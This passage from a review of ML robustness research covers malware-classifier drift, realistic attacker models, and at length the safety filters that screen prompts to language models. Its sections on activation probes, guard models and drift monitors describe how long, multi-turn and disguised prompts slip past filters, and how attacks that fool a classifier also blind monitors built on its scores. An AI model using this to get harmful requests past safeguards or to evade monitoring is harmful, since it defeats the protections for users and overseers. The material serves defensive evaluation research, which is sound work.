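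Whether a wrong bounding box is more dangerous than a missing one depends on the use. Liang and colleagues consider the wrong box more dangerous, because a missing box signals to the rest of the system that something has failed. That is true if the system already has information that a person is there. Otherwise, a car would treat the road as empty. A single robustness score would not distinguish between the two failures.

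### Malware in time order

Security researchers have measured this kind of decline over several years of real data. Malware classifiers are a defence against attackers who keep changing their programs to evade detection, and harmless software also changes. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that published scores for Android malware classifiers, some as high as 0.99, were inflated because researchers had ignored when the apps appeared and what proportion of real apps are malware.

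The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a classifier catches 60 of them but also flags 80 harmless apps. Its precision is 43%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.50. If 900 of the 1,000 apps were malicious, the same classifier would catch 540 and wrongly flag about 9, and its F1 would be about 0.75. F1 rises because there are fewer harmless apps to flag, even though the classifier is no better.

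Time matters because malware comes in families of similar programs. Researchers often mix apps from all years and split them at random into training and test sets. The training set then probably contains a relative of nearly every malicious app in the test set, including apps from families that would be new to a real system.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin, a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that takes the same features.

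| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Years mixed, 90% malware in training and testing | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Years mixed, 10% malware | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018, 10% malware | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Part of the last drop may come from having less training data, since one year contains fewer apps than all five. But Kan and colleagues also tested the classifiers on a mixture of apps from before and after the training period. Drebin scored 0.64 and DeepDrebin 0.62, well above their scores on later apps alone, so new apps do seem harder to classify than old ones.

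Performance in use could be even worse, because Kan and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged. These apps made up about 9% of the collection they drew on and were excluded because their true labels were uncertain, but a phone's security software has to classify them too.

The decline varies with the type of data. Kan and colleagues found less drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files. Regular retraining helps, and they tested ways to reduce the effort involved, such as having experts label only a few new apps or setting aside the ones the classifier is unsure of. Researchers seldom include such updates when they test image defences, so benchmark results may understate how well a regularly updated defence would work in use.

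### What real attackers do

In most benchmarks, the attacker knows everything about the model and computes the worst perturbation they can find. Many security researchers doubt that real attackers do this. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, titled a 2022 position paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack.

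Defences against gradient attacks are hardest to justify for systems that outsiders can't see or query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examines software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Attackers have no access to the model, and they can't change the features it measures as freely as pixels, because those features depend on one another. Simple changes made blindly are more practical than gradient attacks because they require no knowledge of the model. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks in this field take a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

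Even documented attacks on real systems are weaker evidence than they look. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

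There are good replies to this argument. An attacker without gradients can try random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats this as much the same search as a gradient attack, with guesses in place of the gradient. The failure to find such attackers is only weak evidence that they don't exist, because a company that discovers an evasion rarely learns how the attacker made it. The skill required is also falling, since AI agents can now break some published defences by themselves.

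Real attackers can also do things that benchmarks don't allow. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that they have to get past a whole system, usually with little access to the model inside it, but that they don't have to keep their changes invisible, as the phishing pages in NIST's example show. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision systems in use, and that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

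Mamede and colleagues found that attackers with full knowledge of a deepfake classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255 succeeded on nearly 100% of the manipulated images it had detected. Attackers who made the images using one of the other 59 classifiers, without knowing which would work best, succeeded on average only 7% or 20% of the time, depending on the attack. A white-box benchmark, which assumes full knowledge of the classifier, would greatly overstate the danger from this second group.

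But an attacker who can keep trying does much better. Mamede and colleagues also considered an attacker who could use many classifiers, none of which had the target's network design or all of its training data. This attacker would have 60 or 80 altered versions of each image, and at least one version got through for 64% of the images. In practice, the attacker would need a way to find out which version had worked, such as posting them all and seeing which ones stay up.

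## Do safeguards for language models show the same gap?

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users can still get round this training, so many companies also run a separate filter on users' prompts. These filters lose accuracy in much the same way as image defences. They do well on prompts like those their developers collected, but often much worse on longer, newer or disguised ones. Redesigned filters have fixed part of the problem, but disguised attacks still often get past them.

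Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel, so most of these studies don't set a perturbation budget. An attack on a filter is any prompt that gets a harmful request past it, even a plainly worded one.

### Activation probes

The filter that needs the least computation is an activation probe, a small classifier that uses the language model's internal calculations instead of the prompt itself. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe uses the activations from one layer to predict whether the prompt is harmful. This adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway to answer. Running every prompt through a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service.

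The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

score = average over tokens j of w · x_j

Here x_j is the list of activations for token j, and w is a list of weights the probe learns from labelled prompts. The probe flags a prompt if its score is above a threshold.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. These requests are hard to separate from harmless ones because someone defending a computer system asks many of the same questions as someone attacking one.

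The table shows which prompts the team used to train the probes, to choose the threshold (validation) and to test the result.

| Prompts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless | yes | yes | yes |
| Short, harmless, about security | yes | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmless and harmful | yes | no | yes |
| Long, harmless and harmful | no | no | yes |
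| Disguised attacks | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one set, and the harmless user traffic in the training and test sets comes from different Google products. The training set has only about 3,200 prompts, of which 41 are harmful conversations. The test set has about 33,000 short harmless prompts, but the published percentages are consistent with only 231 long attacks (the paper lists more) and 61 harmless conversations.

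### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues made each long prompt by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, as long as several novels. The team left long prompts out of the main training set because they made training 22 times as expensive.

The probe that averages its token scores missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10% and 88%. The harmful request was a tiny part of the text in the long prompts, which nobody had optimised to fool the probes.

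For example, suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 4 and each harmless token a score of −1, and flags any prompt with an overall score above 0. The prompt contains five harmful tokens in a row, and the rest are harmless.

| How the probe combines the token scores | 10-token prompt | 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | 4.0 | −0.7 |
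| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Highest average of any 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The plain average falls below the threshold because 9,995 harmless tokens outnumber the five harmful ones. Attention only raises the prompt length at which this happens. An attention probe uses a softmax, which weights each token in proportion to the exponential of a learned score. If that score is 5 higher for harmful tokens, each of them gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one. The five harmful tokens then have 99% of the weight in the short prompt but only 7% in the long one.

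In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged 0.0% of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks. This contradicts their claim that softmax weighting makes the probe raise too many false alarms on long prompts, though that could happen if a few harmless tokens attracted most of the weight.

Taking the maximum preserves the harmful tokens' score however long the prompt is, but it causes more false alarms on longer prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The maximum would then flag 0.1% of harmless 10-token prompts and 63% of harmless 10,000-token prompts.

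The team's preferred design is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result. With plain averages, as in the example, a single stray token that scores 4 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.5, which doesn't trigger an alarm, while five harmful tokens together still trigger one.

The next table gives the test results. "Maximum" is an attention probe that switches to taking the maximum after training. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at one based on the maximum.

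| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Windows of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
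| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The window probe trained only on short prompts, yet it did nearly as well on long ones as the attention probe, whose training set included them. AlphaEvolve's design also trained only on short prompts, although the search that produced it used some long ones to choose between candidates. Probes therefore failed on long prompts mostly because of how they combined tokens. Similarly, in theory, a classifier that shrinks a large photograph before classifying it can keep the robustness it has on small ones.

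A test without long prompts would not have revealed the flaw. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs with a different language model, on public datasets whose training and test examples were of the same kind. The ordinary attention probe did about as well there as any of the new designs.

### What the new designs did not fix

The window probe still missed about a quarter of the harmful conversations, in which the user begins innocently and becomes explicit only after several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. However, 41 harmful conversations is a very small sample.

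Disguised attacks are even harder to detect. When the team applied publicly known disguises to the short attacks, the window probe missed 2.4% of them, compared with 70.5% for the averaging probe. When a language model wrote a new disguise for each attack, the window probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. The maximum probe missed only 3.9%, but it also flagged 70% of the harmless conversations about security. The team says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

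False alarms mostly affect people who ask about security for good reasons. The window probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions and 7 of the 61 harmless conversations, while Flash flagged 14.1% and 12 of the 61. The window probe flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but attacks are rare, so most prompts are harmless, and that rate would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

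Kramár and colleagues compare filters by combining all the error rates into one score, where lower is better and false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. Flash scores 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, the window probe 2.64% and the smaller Flash Lite 3.71%. The paper gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the published scores fit a weight of 2. These four filters rank the same either way. The probe is therefore a little less accurate than a good language model, but it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

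A cascade combines the two. The probe's score is used alone when it is very low or very high, and the prompt goes to Flash when the score falls in between. Kramár and colleagues report that using Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either alone. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, and the team estimates the cost at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt. The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini in public use.

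### Unfamiliar prompts

*False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts and measured over 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets. On other datasets, accuracy was 15 to 99 percentage points lower. It was close to zero on some of them, while guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Those datasets may have contained only malicious prompts, in which case the probes classified nearly all of them as harmless. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful.

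Guard models, language models trained to label prompts as safe or harmful, can fail in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones.

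With 145 prompts, the second figure could be off by about eight points either way, far less than the 57-point drop. The cause of the drop is less clear. The study suggests that the guard model had overfitted to public benchmarks and was perhaps trained on some of the test prompts. But the new prompts also used professional framing, which may have made them harder.

Filters of this kind can also block harmless prompts. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran prompts labelled harmless, from five kinds of source, through DeBERTa, a small text network trained to flag unsafe prompts. It flagged 62% of the creative-writing prompts. Leong removed these from the later tests as wrongly labelled, but at that rate, many of the flags were probably false alarms.

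Developers may need only a few harmful examples to train a probe, at least for simple tasks. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and a language model's dishonest answers. Each probe got one to ten examples of what to detect, plus either an equal number of ordinary examples or all the available ones.

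For spam, using all 1,750 ordinary emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 4.5 points on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of spam they caught rose by 9.3 points. For dishonesty, using 340 honest answers raised AUROC by 5.5 points and the share caught by 3.4 points. The AUROC advantage nearly disappeared once the probes had 50 or more examples of what to detect. Adding examples written by a language model also helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

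These gains didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages rather than emails, the additional ordinary examples raised AUROC by 1.2 points but lowered the spam detection rate by 3.1 points. They also used only emails that the underlying language model could classify correctly, which makes the task easier for the probe. They warn that spam is a relatively simple concept, and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

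None of their tests involved an attacker. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues suggests that a probe trained on a few examples could be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be easy to fool.

### Monitoring for a change in traffic

A developer may not notice when a filter starts to fail. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, nothing signals an error, because nobody labels live traffic as it arrives. Leong tested a monitor that looks for changes in the classifier's scores, which needs no labels. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from harmless prompts and calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

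D = largest value over s of | share of recent scores up to s − share of reference scores up to s |

If 95% of the reference scores are at most 0.5 but only 60% of the recent scores are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on harmless traffic.

Leong tried this on DeBERTa, a similar small classifier, and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 others, such as paraphrased attacks, attacks in mixed languages, or prompts from public collections of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training). The monitor detected the switch in 86.8% of runs, after about 40 prompts on average when it used the 100-score window. In the other runs, it raised an alarm too early or also raised one in a matching run with no switch.

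This is a much easier task than noticing that a filter has become less accurate. The traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, which would rarely happen to a real service. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, at least 20% had to change before the monitor raised an alarm in four runs out of five. One of the five kinds of change was supposed to place a harmful passage inside a long text, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received nothing harmful for 200 of the 300 long texts.

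Variety in harmless traffic also raised false alarms for language models. Leong set the threshold on prompts from one dataset, then ran the DeBERTa monitor on 3,768 harmless prompts from all five kinds of source. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Zhou and colleagues had warned of this weakness in their detector for batches of images. Setting the threshold again on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, which is a simple fix if the developer has a representative sample and the traffic doesn't change again.

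The monitor did worst against attacks that worked. Leong used 22 prompts altered to fool DeBERTa as the new traffic. When the monitor used DeBERTa's scores, it missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack makes the classifier score a harmful prompt as harmless, so a monitor that uses only the scores has little to detect. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores, and the monitor detected the change in those scores in 14 of 40 runs. These counts are rough, because every run drew on the same 22 prompts and the software cut the altered part off four of them. They suggest that scores from a second classifier, which the attacker did not target, give better warning than scores from the first.

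### Larger models and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are harder to fool, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most tests involved classification, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review was positive. The attacker could add a short piece of text to each input.

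Making a model larger did not, on its own, reliably protect it. In classifying film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in judging which of two words was longer. Image networks have benefited more consistently from size, but mostly in studies that also used adversarial training.

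Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and unaltered text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training of image models has usually lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but their training took more computation in total because each round took much more.

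The robustness carried over only partly to unfamiliar attacks. The models had been trained on adversarial text at the end of the input. When the attacker placed it slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less, but no model resisted reliably when the text came at the beginning. Models of every size did resist a weaker type of attack that was absent from their training.

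For the spam task, Howe and colleagues also estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the computation used for training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much to double the amount the attacker needs.

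The defender's disadvantage shrank as models got larger. If that trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend, but none of the models in the study had reached that point. The forecast also depends on the attacker using the kind of attack the model trained on. Extra training raised the compute an attacker needed even more slowly when the attack was unfamiliar.
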